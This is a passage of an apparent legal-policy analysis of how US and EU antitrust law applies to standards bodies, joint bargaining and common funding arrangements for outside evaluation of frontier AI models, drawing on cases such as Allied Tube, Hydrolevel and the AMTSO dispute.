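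Market definition depends more on what customers would accept as a substitute than on a shared label. In April 2026, a federal court in Hawaii rejected a proposed market for flights between Hawaii and the US mainland because a flight to San Francisco does not replace one to Boston (A&O Shearman, *Federal District Court Dismisses Antitrust Suit To Unwind Airline Merger*, 2026). By the same logic, "AI evaluation" may be too broad a market, because a developer that needs to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen cannot use a test for deception instead.

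Suppose the three evaluators in the running example sell $30 million of pre-release evaluations a year, including $9 million for biological risks. Their combined share ranges from very small to very large depending on which market is used, though the market totals here are invented.

| Candidate market | Total value | The three firms' part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of biological risks | $10 million | $9 million | 90% |
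| All paid outside evaluation | $50 million | $30 million | 60% |
| All evaluation, including developers' own testing | $400 million | $30 million | 7.5% |

With a 7.5 per cent market share, the firms would fall below the European Commission's 10 per cent threshold for agreements between competitors. The Commission generally regards agreements below that threshold as having no appreciable effect, unless the agreements restrict competition by object. At 60 per cent, the firms would have a serious problem in either system, but much lower shares can also cause trouble. Mondaq's *Anti-Steering Provisions Remain In Antitrust Limelight* reports that in October 2026 a New York court accepted an alleged share of 25 to 30 per cent as sufficient evidence of a hospital's market power at an early stage of a case, partly because entry into healthcare is difficult.

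The firms would prefer the widest market, but in-house testing does not replace outside testing for a developer that needs an independent opinion. The Code of Practice generally expects such an opinion for models with systemic risk. A developer that only wants technical feedback could more easily do the work itself, so a court might separate the two kinds of demand.

When developers form the body, their share of evaluation purchases matters, because they are the buyers. Three developers might account for 80 per cent of all spending on outside evaluation but only 40 per cent of sales in a broad market for AI models that includes openly published ones. Their share of model sales would then understate their power over evaluators, who could find little work elsewhere if the three agreed to offer them all the same poor terms. In *Buist* the developers' position as sellers matters, and the companies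 there have reason to argue that cheaper or openly published models are good substitutes for a paid subscription.

Certifying auditors could become a separate market, in which the standards body supplies the certificates auditors need. A new body starts with no market share and may never gain much power if governments and insurers accept certificates from several bodies. But it could control the whole market within a year if the large developers all insist on its certificate, even without charging for it.

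Owners of safety tooling usually start with little power over price, because a dissatisfied user of a free framework such as Inspect can modify it or write another. If a standards body required one particular test set for every major release, developers would have to use it even if equally good ones existed, and its owner could charge more because they couldn't switch.

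## Writing the standard through a fair procedure

Firms that adopt a common standard agree, at least implicitly, not to make or buy some things outside it. If rivals reached that agreement privately, they might face a boycott claim. When they reach it in a standards committee, American courts usually apply the rule of reason, and the European Commission usually finds no restriction of competition if the procedure was fair. Both systems allow this because a standard can give buyers something that firms acting separately could not. For example, a customer comparing two evaluation reports learns more if both evaluators worked under the same known conditions.

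A standard can also hurt customers by removing a product some of them wanted, ending competition on quality, shutting out a new rival or making it easier for firms to watch each other's prices. Judges can rarely tell whether 20 days of testing is technically better than 10, so they look closely at who chose the number and how.

### A packed vote

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, the most influential set of wiring rules in the United States. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, revised the code every three years. Many states and cities adopted it as law with little or no change, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not conform to it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Indian Head, which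 made plastic conduit, proposed that the code allow it too. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, arranged with other steel interests to pack the meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership and attendance. Allied's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and none of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

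A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before trebling. The jurors accepted that Allied had broken no rule of the association and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but they still found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The trial judge then overturned the verdict, ruling that Allied had been petitioning government, which the law protects. Allied argued that the best way to influence legislatures was to influence the code they copied.

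The Supreme Court rejected that argument seven to two. No government had given the association any authority, and some of those voting stood to gain from keeping plastic out. Allied had also gone beyond persuasion by organising the decision itself. The Court worried that under Allied's theory competitors could fix a price and claim immunity by proposing it to a regulator. It added that an association cannot make its members' anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that lack safeguards against bias. The justices ruled only on immunity, and the damages covered only the code's direct effect on the market, not harm from its adoption into law.

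AI developers may therefore lobby Congress together for a weak testing rule. If they fill a standards body with their own employees to get the same rule, they risk liability for the rule's effect on the market, even if legislatures are likely to copy it. Limiting each corporate group to one vote would have stopped Allied's 155 recruits, but would not help where developers hold most of the corporate votes from the start.

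### A safety ruling written for a competitor

Bias can also enter after the vote, when someone interprets the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) involved a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, wrote the boiler code that 46 states had adopted. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, whose version included a time delay.

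John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to draw a negative answer. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as unofficial, which let him avoid consulting the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it on the society's stationery without checking it.

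The reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. But a cut-off mounted high enough could delay and still act in time. McDonnell & Miller nevertheless had its salesmen tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. ASME later wrote that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value. ASME investigated but did not discover that James had helped write the original letter, and it concluded that its officials had acted properly.

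ASME argued in court that it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The majority held it liable anyway because Hardin had apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably take his answer as ASME's own. They reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers, and that holding it liable only for conduct it had approved would reward it for failing to check on them. Three dissenters pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that a single fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to potentially crippling damages. The majority did not decide how to treat a challenge to a good-faith interpretation that had reasonable support in health or safety.

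An AI standards body will receive similar inquiries. If its standard calls for grey-box access, a developer may ask whether an interface that shows log-probabilities but no activations is enough. An employee of a rival developer should not write the answer. The body could require two people with no stake in the result to approve each interpretation, and it could notify the affected firms and let them appeal.

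### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress drew on both cases when it passed the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. It had protected joint research in 1984, then added joint production in 1993 and renamed the law the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The 2004 Act extended the same protections to standards bodies. Congress found that these bodies do not profit from antitrust violations, have little money to defend lawsuits and might cut back their work if the threat of liability remained.

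A body must first qualify through its procedures. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2022) covers organisations that develop voluntary consensus standards using procedures with five attributes:

- **Openness:** affected parties receive notice and have a chance to take part.
- **Balance of interests:** no single group of interested persons dominates the work.
- **Due process:** participants get enough time and information to respond to drafts, and the body handles conflicting views impartially.
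- **Appeals:** someone who loses can challenge the decision.
- **Consensus:** the participants reach substantial agreement after considering all views and objections.

These attributes come from Circular A-119, the Office of Management and Budget's policy on standards for federal agencies. Congress referred to the 1998 version, which defines only consensus. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) also defines the others. Its definition of due process, as quoted in the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings, includes full access to other participants' views. The 2016 definitions help courts interpret the Act but are not part of it.

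Next, the body's conduct must count as standards development. This includes writing, revising and interpreting a standard, and using it to check whether products conform. An interpretation like Hardin's would now fall within the definition if ASME's procedures qualified. Congress excluded three kinds of conduct:

1. Competitors may not exchange information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the standards work reasonably requires it.
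2. They may not divide markets among themselves.
3. They may not set or restrain the price of any good or service.

A body that fixed evaluators' daily rates, or assigned each evaluator to one developer, would lose the Act's protection for that part of its work.

If the body and its conduct both qualify, a court must apply the rule of reason to the body, even if it has not notified anyone. To limit damages, however, the body must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Justice Department requires the filing within 90 days of the start of the work, with documents showing the work's nature and scope. One of the two agencies then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, normally within 30 days, and the rest of the filing stays confidential. If the work later changes significantly, the body must file again to cover the new work.

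Once the notification takes effect, anyone who sues the body over the notified work can recover only actual damages, interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages.

The companies that take part do not share this protection. The FTC explained when the Act became law that the term "standards development organization" does not include the participants. The Act also does not change the liability of participants whose business stands to benefit directly from the standard. If the conduit vote took place today in a qualifying body that had filed notice of its work, the body would owe at most $3.8 million in damages, plus interest and costs, while Allied Tube would still owe $11.4 million. A claimant would therefore have good reason to sue the members as well as the body, or instead of it.

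Companies can get protection for themselves under the older part of the law, which covers the parties to a joint venture. Its definition of a joint venture includes experimentation, developing or testing basic engineering techniques, and exchanging research information. Three developers who set up a laboratory to find better tests for deception could probably file notice of it. But the definition excludes most agreements that restrict how the parties market or provide their own products, so a promise by the same developers not to release models until the laboratory had tested them would probably not be protected.

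### Outside testers in a body run by vendors

The closest precedent for AI evaluation is a dispute over the testing of cybersecurity products. NSS Labs tested these products and sold reports comparing them. It belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), in which product vendors greatly outnumbered testers. In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a standard that required testers to show vendors their test plans in advance. NSS Labs objected that vendors could then tailor their products to the test. It sued AMTSO and several vendors, alleging that the vendors had agreed not to work with any tester that did not follow the standard.

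AMTSO invoked the 2004 Act to block claims that it had broken the law per se. The Justice Department, which had reportedly opened a civil investigation that February, unexpectedly intervened. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified under the Act. AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers, and the department thought it should have to prove that its procedures were balanced. The department argued that a dominant group can defeat the other safeguards. For instance, if a body has 20 votes and requires 70 per cent approval, 14 vendors can pass a rule without any tester's support.

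In August 2019, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. Its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* found no facts suggesting that AMTSO itself had joined the alleged boycott. AMTSO did not sell security products or hire testers, and its standard was not mandatory. The court also found no plausible case against ESET, a vendor that had voted against the standard. In December NSS Labs (2019) dropped the suit, so the case never reached a trial on AMTSO's procedures. The law firm Schwabe, commenting on the ruling, saw little evidence that the Act had limited liability as its supporters had hoped.

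A voluntary standard thus helped AMTSO more than the Act did. The ruling is less reassuring for an AI body whose members hire evaluators and promise to enforce its rules, because those promises would be the evidence of agreement that NSS Labs lacked.

### Could the proposed AI bodies qualify?

Being founded by three developers would not automatically disqualify the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, because the 2004 Act's requirements concern procedures. If the founders kept enough votes to pass any rule they liked, the body would very likely fail the balance requirement. Adding two academics to a board of twelve would hardly change that. The founders would need to give real influence to evaluators, smaller developers, companies that publish weights, and the businesses and public bodies that rely on test results. Appeals would also have to go to people the founders could not overrule.

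The Justice Department has recently shown particular concern about buyers who control a standards body. In June 2025, it and the Patent and Trademark Office filed a statement in a patent case against Samsung. According to MLex's *DOJ, USPTO warn of anticompetitive harm in standards-development organizations* (2025), they warned that large purchasers working together can exercise monopsony power, the buyers' equivalent of monopoly. The case was about patented technology, but the warning could also apply to AI evaluation, because large developers are the main buyers of outside evaluations.

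A body made up only of evaluators would also have a conflict of interest. It might know more about testing than anyone else, but its members would gain if the standard required longer engagements or more tests. Developers and report users would need enough influence to prevent the evaluators from dominating. The AI Evaluator Forum's procedure could still be unfair, even if it invited comments from everyone, if only evaluators voted and heard appeals.

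The 2004 Act requires balance, but how much is unclear. *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) traces the requirement to a 1980 version of the circular, which directed bodies to invite a broad range of interested groups but set no quotas. ASTM International, a large standards organisation, requires that voting users, consumers and general-interest members on its committees together at least equal the producers in number. A new AI body could adopt a similar rule as evidence of balance, but the Act does not require it.

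Failing to qualify under the Act does not make a body's standard illegal. Congress left the existing law unchanged for bodies outside the Act, and courts had mostly applied the rule of reason to product standards long before 2004. But the body would lose the guarantee that courts would apply that rule, as well as its chance to avoid triple damages.

### The European conditions

The European Commission covers standards in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies Article 101 to cooperation among competitors. The chapter on standardisation offers a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which the Commission will normally see no restriction of competition. The law firm Bird & Bird lists the four conditions from the earlier guidelines, which the Commission kept in 2023:

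1. Participation in writing the standard is unrestricted.
2. The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
3. Nobody has an obligation to comply with it.
4. Anyone who wants to use it can get access on FRAND terms, meaning fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory ones.

Unrestricted participation means all competitors in the affected markets can take part, and the standards body must allocate voting rights by objective and non-discriminatory rules. Transparency requires the body to tell interested parties about upcoming, current and finished work in good time. FRAND access matters most when a standard depends on patents or, in AI evaluation, on a private test set.

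Unlike the 2004 Act, the safe harbour covers the agreement itself, so it helps the participating companies as well as the standards body. It is also less formal, because nobody files a notification. It covers technical and quality requirements, such as how long a test should last. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the Commission now has a separate chapter for standard contract terms, which would include publication rights and payment.

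A body that fails to meet one condition loses the safe harbour, but the Commission does not presume that it has broken the law. The body must assess whether the standard harms competition in its actual context. If the standard does, the participants can still claim the Article 101(3) exemption. The body's case would be easier if firms could choose among several competing standards than if a single standard controlled access to the market.

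Some standards are restrictions by object. The Commission gives an example close to *Allied Tube*, in which producers of an established product collude to keep a new technology out of an existing standard. But a complaint from a firm whose technology was left out can fail if the procedure was fair. EMC, a Swedish developer of a new type of cement, complained that established producers had used a European cement standard to shut it out. The Commission rejected the complaint after examining how the standard had come about, and the General Court upheld that decision in 2010.

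### A 30-day testing clause

Suppose three large developers set up a standards body and draft this clause: "Before releasing any model, a member must give an approved outside evaluator 30 working days to test the final version." They plan to vote on it themselves and then invite other developers to join.

| Point | Under the US Act | Under the EU safe harbour | Problem with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
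| Participation | Openness and balance of interests | All affected competitors can take part | Only the three founders vote |
| Procedure | Due process, consensus and appeals | Transparent adoption | Others see the clause after the vote |
| Duty to comply | The standard must be voluntary | No obligation | Members "must" comply |
| Access to required tools or rights | Reasonable, non-discriminatory terms for relevant intellectual property | FRAND terms | A required private test set would need a licence |
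| Prices | No fixing of prices | Price fixing restricts competition by object | None, unless the body also sets evaluators' fees |

In the United States, the body probably would not qualify under the 2004 Act. A claimant could call the clause an agreement among rivals to hold back their products for six weeks. A court might still apply the rule of reason, as it might to the three evaluators' 20-day minimum. The founders would then have to defend the clause without the presumption of fairness that a better procedure might have given them.

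In Europe, the most serious defect would be the binding duty on members to sell only products that comply with the standard. According to the Commission's guidelines, such a duty significantly increases the risk to competition and in some circumstances can restrict competition by object. The exemption would offer limited help because the Commission considers that making a standard binding on an industry is in principle not indispensable.

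The founders could invite everyone and still exclude rivals by writing a clause that is too expensive for them to meet. If an evaluator charges $10,000 a day, 30 days of evaluation cost $300,000 per release, or $1.2 million a year for four releases. That is 0.006 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion and 24 per cent for one with $5 million. These figures leave out the harm from delay, which may be worse for a small company that needs to sell a new model before a larger rival matches it.

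Companies that publish weights could face an additional burden. They often release one model in several sizes, and other people then publish modified versions. If every version counts as a release, testing a family of ten models would cost $3 million. A company that sells access through its own interface might avoid most of the 30-day delay by giving selected customers a "preview", but a company that publishes weights doesn't have that option. Because it cannot recall the weights, however, it has a serious reason to test carefully before publication, so the body should not simply exempt it.

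A better clause would apply only to models above a stated level of capability and let one evaluation cover closely related models. The evaluator could finish early once it had completed the required tests. The clause could also require developers to allow up to 30 working days of testing only before claiming to meet the standard, so that others could release models without making that claim. This would remove the general obligation to comply, though the effect would depend on whether members then refused to deal with developers that did not make the claim.

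The small developers who would bear these costs are the most likely to notice them in a draft. If the body asks them for cost estimates and records its reasons for accepting or rejecting the changes they propose, it improves the standard and collects evidence for a later case.

### Whether balance slows safety work

Some developers may object that AI safety cannot wait for this procedure. New models can arrive every few months, while formal standards often take years. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for standards supporting the EU AI Act. Consensus may also weaken a rule, since the companies that would find it most expensive get a say in writing it. The dissenters in *Allied Tube* also worried that people who help write safety codes would now face antitrust liability for doing so.

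The American government once accepted part of this objection. In 1982 it removed the mandatory procedures from Circular A-119, calling them "inappropriate, burdensome and costly". In 1983 the Federal Trade Commission's staff doubted that quotas achieved their purpose. Contreras recounts that it is hard to sort people into groups and find representatives who really speak for them. Consumers often lack the time or money to take part. Even where a voting committee is balanced, industry experts may do most of the drafting in smaller working groups.

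However, these are mostly arguments against rigid quotas. When the Justice Department supported the 1982 change, it also urged officials to promote open proceedings because private standards could seriously harm competition. A small group of experts can still write the first draft quickly if others can change it before it becomes final. With two weeks for drafting, 30 days for comments and ten days for a vote, a body could adopt a narrow testing standard in less than two months. The body could also let the standard take effect during an appeal and set a date to review it.

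The chapter the Commission revised in 2023 is more flexible about open participation, according to IEU Monitoring, an EU policy news service. A body may limit participation for a time to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can join at the major milestones. A three-company drafting group could therefore be acceptable in October if its rivals had a real chance to revise the text in November. It would be much harder to defend if only those three companies could vote.

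A developer that sees an urgent danger can also adopt the draft for its own models the same day. It needs its rivals' agreement only if it wants to bind them too, and outsiders have the most to lose from a rushed vote in that case. Speed can also produce a worse safety rule. At AMTSO, the vendors wanted to see test plans in advance, and the testers could explain how advance access might let a weak product pass.

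## Bargaining jointly over access for evaluators

Product vendors outnumbered testers in the standards body AMTSO. AI evaluators who expect to be outnumbered in a body run by developers could stay outside it and bargain with the developers as a group. An evaluator bargaining alone is in a weak position. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies without uniform rules. Many evaluators are small and depend on money from the companies they assess, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

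Separate bargaining is also slow, because each contract has to settle access, security, confidentiality, liability and publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests contract templates so that the parties do not have to start from scratch each time.

American and EU antitrust law have exceptions for particular groups, such as farmers and, through the labour exemptions, workers, but neither has a general exception for weak sellers who face strong buyers. Organisations that sell or donate evaluations are therefore mostly subject to the ordinary antitrust tests, and their legal risk depends on which terms they discuss together and how firmly they commit to them.

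### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is the closest thing evaluators have to common terms. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which has twelve member organisations according to Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist and dates it to 4 December 2025.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of the document's clauses. Under section 2.2, the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under section 2.4, the evaluator "clearly disclosed" its potential conflicts of interest. Because these clauses are in the past tense, an evaluator can confirm each condition after finishing a job. The checklist adds narrower questions, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer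 or a direct competitor.

Evaluators adopt AEF-1 rather than sign it, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all used it. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, follows it in every assessment. It asks developers for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results and never allows developers to redact unfavourable findings. But it decides for itself what to charge, asking some companies to cover its costs and taking no money from others.

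As SecureBio applies it, AEF-1 lets an evaluator accept a job with poor access and tell readers what was missing. That makes AEF-1 a recommendation combined with a disclosure rule, and it leaves developers free to compete by offering more access.

The Forum went further in an open letter of 18 September 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

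1. Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to a short and narrow redaction process.
4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees.

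More than 100 people signed the letter, including the chief executives of Transluce and FAR.AI and staff of METR and SecureBio. All signed in a personal capacity, so their organisations promised nothing. That helps, but a claimant could still offer a chief executive's signature as evidence of what the organisation meant to do. The letter is mostly public advocacy addressed to developers, which carries little risk. The riskiest words are in the closing section, where the signatories say they want such conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". A legislature could lawfully enforce them, but evaluators who did so by jointly refusing work would be making a different kind of agreement.

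Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too weak. He points to a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was still "No". The Forum could fix this by requiring evaluators to disclose job discussions and recent employment, which would hardly affect competition. A ban on using anyone with such ties would shrink an already small pool of experts, so the Forum would need better reasons for it.

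He also describes close personal links among the Forum's members. For instance, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Such links are lawful, but they give competing evaluators more chances to discuss their next offers in private, and a claimant would look for evidence in those links.

### From a template to a binding minimum

Evaluators and developers can each coordinate in five ways, listed here from the least to the most risky.

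| Step | Evaluators together | Developers together |
|---|---|---|
| Publish model terms | Post a draft contract with alternative clauses | Post a draft contract with alternative levels of access |
| Recommend terms | Advise members to ask for 20 business days | Advise members to offer 20 business days |
| Disclose actual terms | Publish the conditions each member worked under | Publish the conditions each member granted |
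| Negotiate together | Send one team to settle terms for all | Send one team to settle terms for all |
| Bind the members | Promise to accept nothing less | Promise to grant nothing more |

A **model contract** saves drafting time and leaves the decisions to the parties. Under the standard terms chapter of its Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission considers such contracts unlikely to harm competition if all competitors in the market can help write them, nobody has to use them, and anyone can obtain them. It makes an exception for terms that define the product itself, because their widespread use can reduce variety. A clause fixing every evaluation at 20 days would raise that concern, but a clause on returning borrowed laptops would not. If the terms influence the prices customers pay, the Commission regards them as a restriction by object.

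Recommending one version adds some risk because, in Europe, an association's recommendation can count as a decision. In the United States, a claimant would need evidence that the members had agreed to follow it. The body can reduce the risk in both systems by explaining its reasons, telling members they may depart from the recommendation, and not asking those who do so to explain why.

The antitrust risk of disclosing terms depends mostly on when they are disclosed and to whom. OpenAI's assessors have published many of their conditions, so a rival evaluator can ask for the same or better. Private exchanges about current or future terms are riskier. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let employees proceed with a claim that 14 oil companies had held down salaries by sharing detailed, recent and unpublished pay data. The court applied the rule of reason and did not require the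 employees to allege an agreement on any particular salary. Developers that privately compare what they plan to offer METR would create similar evidence. A public register of signed contracts, with sensitive details removed, would be safer.

Developers have so far mostly described their use of outside evaluators in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) outlined its members' practices for using outside assessors "where appropriate". According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in September 2026 pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Because the pledge is so general, each company can decide how much access to grant.

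When competitors negotiate together, they replace several offers with one. Sellers can easily slip into this, as *North Texas Specialty Physicians v. FTC* (2008) shows. An association of several hundred doctors in Fort Worth asked each doctor for the lowest fee he or she would accept from insurers, reported the averages to its members, and then used those averages as minimum fees when it dealt with insurers. An appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding of unlawful price fixing, even though each doctor could still accept or reject individual contracts.

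The three evaluators in the running example could make the same mistake with a survey. If their association asked for each firm's minimum daily rate, told the firms that the average was $10,000 and rejected lower offers on their behalf, it would have fixed a price even though no one signed a price agreement. A neutral messenger would be safer, because it would pass each developer's offer to each evaluator separately, without sharing the answers or advising anyone how to reply.

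**Binding the members** takes away the remaining choice. The main American precedent on doing this through a standard contract comes from the film industry.

### The film distributors' standard contract

In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corp. v. United States* (1930), ten film distributors controlling about 60 per cent of the business had agreed to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract that sent disputes to arbitration. If a cinema refused to arbitrate or ignored an award, all the distributors could demand a security deposit, and they would stop supplying the cinema if it did not pay. A cinema in a dispute with one distributor could therefore lose its films from the other nine.

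The distributors argued that arbitration suited their industry and that the contract resulted from six years of discussion and experiment. The Supreme Court accepted that arbitration might well be useful, but it held unanimously that the arrangement unreasonably restrained trade. The distributors had given up their freedom to offer other terms and had agreed to act jointly against cinemas that did not comply.

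The distributors had not fixed ticket prices or rental fees, so the case is a warning about agreements on non-price terms. If the large developers agreed to admit evaluators only under one contract, and to shut out any evaluator that broke it with one of them, they would be repeating most of the distributors' scheme. Evaluators could do the same by agreeing to stop working with any developer that rejected the Forum's five conditions.

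The case does not make every standard contract illegal. The Court decided it before the modern division between the per se rule and the rule of reason had settled, and under the agreement at issue nobody could offer different terms. AEF-1 has neither the exclusive contract nor the joint penalty.

### Which terms count as price

A body can lower its risk considerably by leaving price out of the negotiations. Fixing an evaluator's fee is the obvious danger, but American courts consider everything that affects what a customer actually pays. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers agreed to stop giving retailers interest-free short-term credit. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule because ending free credit was equivalent to ending a discount.

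Developers often pay partly in kind. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and METR, which is funded by donations, accepts model access and tokens (units of model use). Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 for a job and also gets $50,000 worth of computing. If developers agree to stop providing the computing, they cut the evaluator's total compensation by 20 per cent without mentioning the fee. They could hardly defend that as an agreement on technical terms.

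Publication rights are different because they mainly affect what readers learn. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers be allowed to redact only narrow categories of sensitive information. Evaluators who jointly recommend these terms can argue that the terms make reports more credible and so improve the product. A joint refusal to sign any contract with a slightly broader redaction clause would be harder to defend.

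The same paper describes an "exit clause", which lets a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. Some developers might refuse to take part without one. A single developer may insist on the clause, but if all the large developers agreed to insist on it, no evaluator could take its work to a company with a better publication policy, and no developer would lose anything by being secretive.

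Rules about hiring need particular care. Charnock and colleagues discuss cooling-off periods before an evaluator's employee may join a developer it assessed or that developer's competitors. These would make employees less tempted to write a favorable report in the hope of a job. But if the developers agreed among themselves not to hire evaluators' staff for a year, they would restrict competition for workers. American enforcers may prosecute bare no-hire agreements as crimes. In 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for conduct that included agreeing not to poach each other's employees.

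Legislation sets the banking and audit rules that Charnock and colleagues cite as models, so employers in those fields did not need a private agreement. Without a similar law, an evaluator could write a short cooling-off period into its own employment contracts, where local law allows. It could also require staff to disclose job offers and leave the project.

### Developers as joint buyers

The Sherman Act protects sellers as well as buyers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), three Californian sugar refiners had agreed to pay a uniform price for beets. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal even though the injured parties were the farmers who sold the beets. Developers that agreed to pay evaluators no more than $8,000 a day would be in the same position as the refiners.

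A joint project that needs to buy something has a better defence. In *Addamax v. Open Software Foundation* (1998), several computer makers, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital, had set up a nonprofit foundation to develop an operating system. The foundation invited bids for the security software and chose SecureWare's. Addamax, a losing bidder, alleged that the computer makers had used their combined power to push down the price of security software.

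The First Circuit thought the rule of reason applied, because the foundation was producing something new and had to decide what to pay for the parts. The court did not have to weigh the benefits against the harm, because it upheld the trial judge's finding that Addamax's business had failed for other reasons. The case therefore offers developers only limited support. It helps a joint laboratory that chooses one evaluator for its own research, but not developers that agree on what each will pay for its own evaluations.

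*Sony Electronics v. Soundview Technologies* (2001) was closer to plain bargaining. Soundview said its patent covered the V-chip, which lets parents block television programmes and which federal rules required in new sets. It alleged that television makers had used their trade association to agree on the royalty they would pay. A federal court in Connecticut refused to dismiss the claim. Soundview eventually lost because the court found that the manufacturers had not infringed its patent, so the alleged agreement had not deprived it of royalties it was owed. The early ruling still shows that manufacturers risk an antitrust claim if they discuss a maximum price through a trade association, even for technology they are legally required to install.

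The European Commission considers it joint purchasing when buyers openly negotiate and conclude a deal with the supplier together, or buy through a common body. It considers them a buyers' cartel when they coordinate their prices or tactics but each still deals with the supplier as if it were acting alone. The Commission advises joint purchasers to tell suppliers that they are negotiating for a group and to put the group's scope and rules in writing.

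It applied this distinction in 2020, when it fined three buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million. A fourth escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had swapped price information and coordinated their tactics before and during their separate talks with sellers. Three developers would be doing much the same if they agreed on the limits by telephone and then each sent METR a separate offer.

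Open joint purchasing can still restrict competition by effect. The Commission considers this unlikely if the buyers' combined share is no more than 15 per cent in both the purchasing market and the market in which they sell. The three large developers in the earlier example account for 80 per cent of spending on outside evaluation and 40 per cent of model sales, so they exceed both limits.

#### A common fund for evaluators

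Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest. The aim is to stop assessors from depending on the company they judge. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) addresses the same problem and treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate questions.

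The fund would be a joint buyer and could be extremely powerful. If it replaced the three developers' separate purchases in the example, one organisation would control 80 per cent of demand, and an evaluator it rejected might have to close. Koivula and Tlaie recognise the antitrust problem and suggest that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That would help keep developers from sharing secrets or punishing a critical evaluator, but it would not reduce the fund's buying power.

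A buyers' cartel usually does harm by making sellers earn less and supply less, but a well-run fund could have the opposite effect if it paid for many evaluations that nobody buys today. To make that case, the fund should let evaluators propose their own prices, select several evaluators, and leave developers free to commission more work elsewhere. It should also avoid a maximum daily rate, even a generous one, because evaluators would have little reason to compete below it and no way to charge more for unusually difficult work.

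### Stating licence terms before the standard is fixed

Standards bodies have long faced a related problem with patents. Before a body sets a standard, it can choose among several technologies. Afterwards, manufacturers may have to use a particular patent, and its owner can charge more because switching has become expensive. A body can reduce this "hold-up" by learning the price before it sets the standard, but its members may then be tempted to bargain over that price together.

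The US Justice Department has dealt with this mainly through business review letters, which state whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2006 it reviewed a policy of VITA, a trade association that writes standards for a type of computer architecture. Members of VITA's working groups had to disclose relevant patents and declare the highest royalty and most restrictive other terms they would demand. They could later change these terms only in the licensee's favour. The policy barred members from negotiating or discussing specific licence terms at their meetings.

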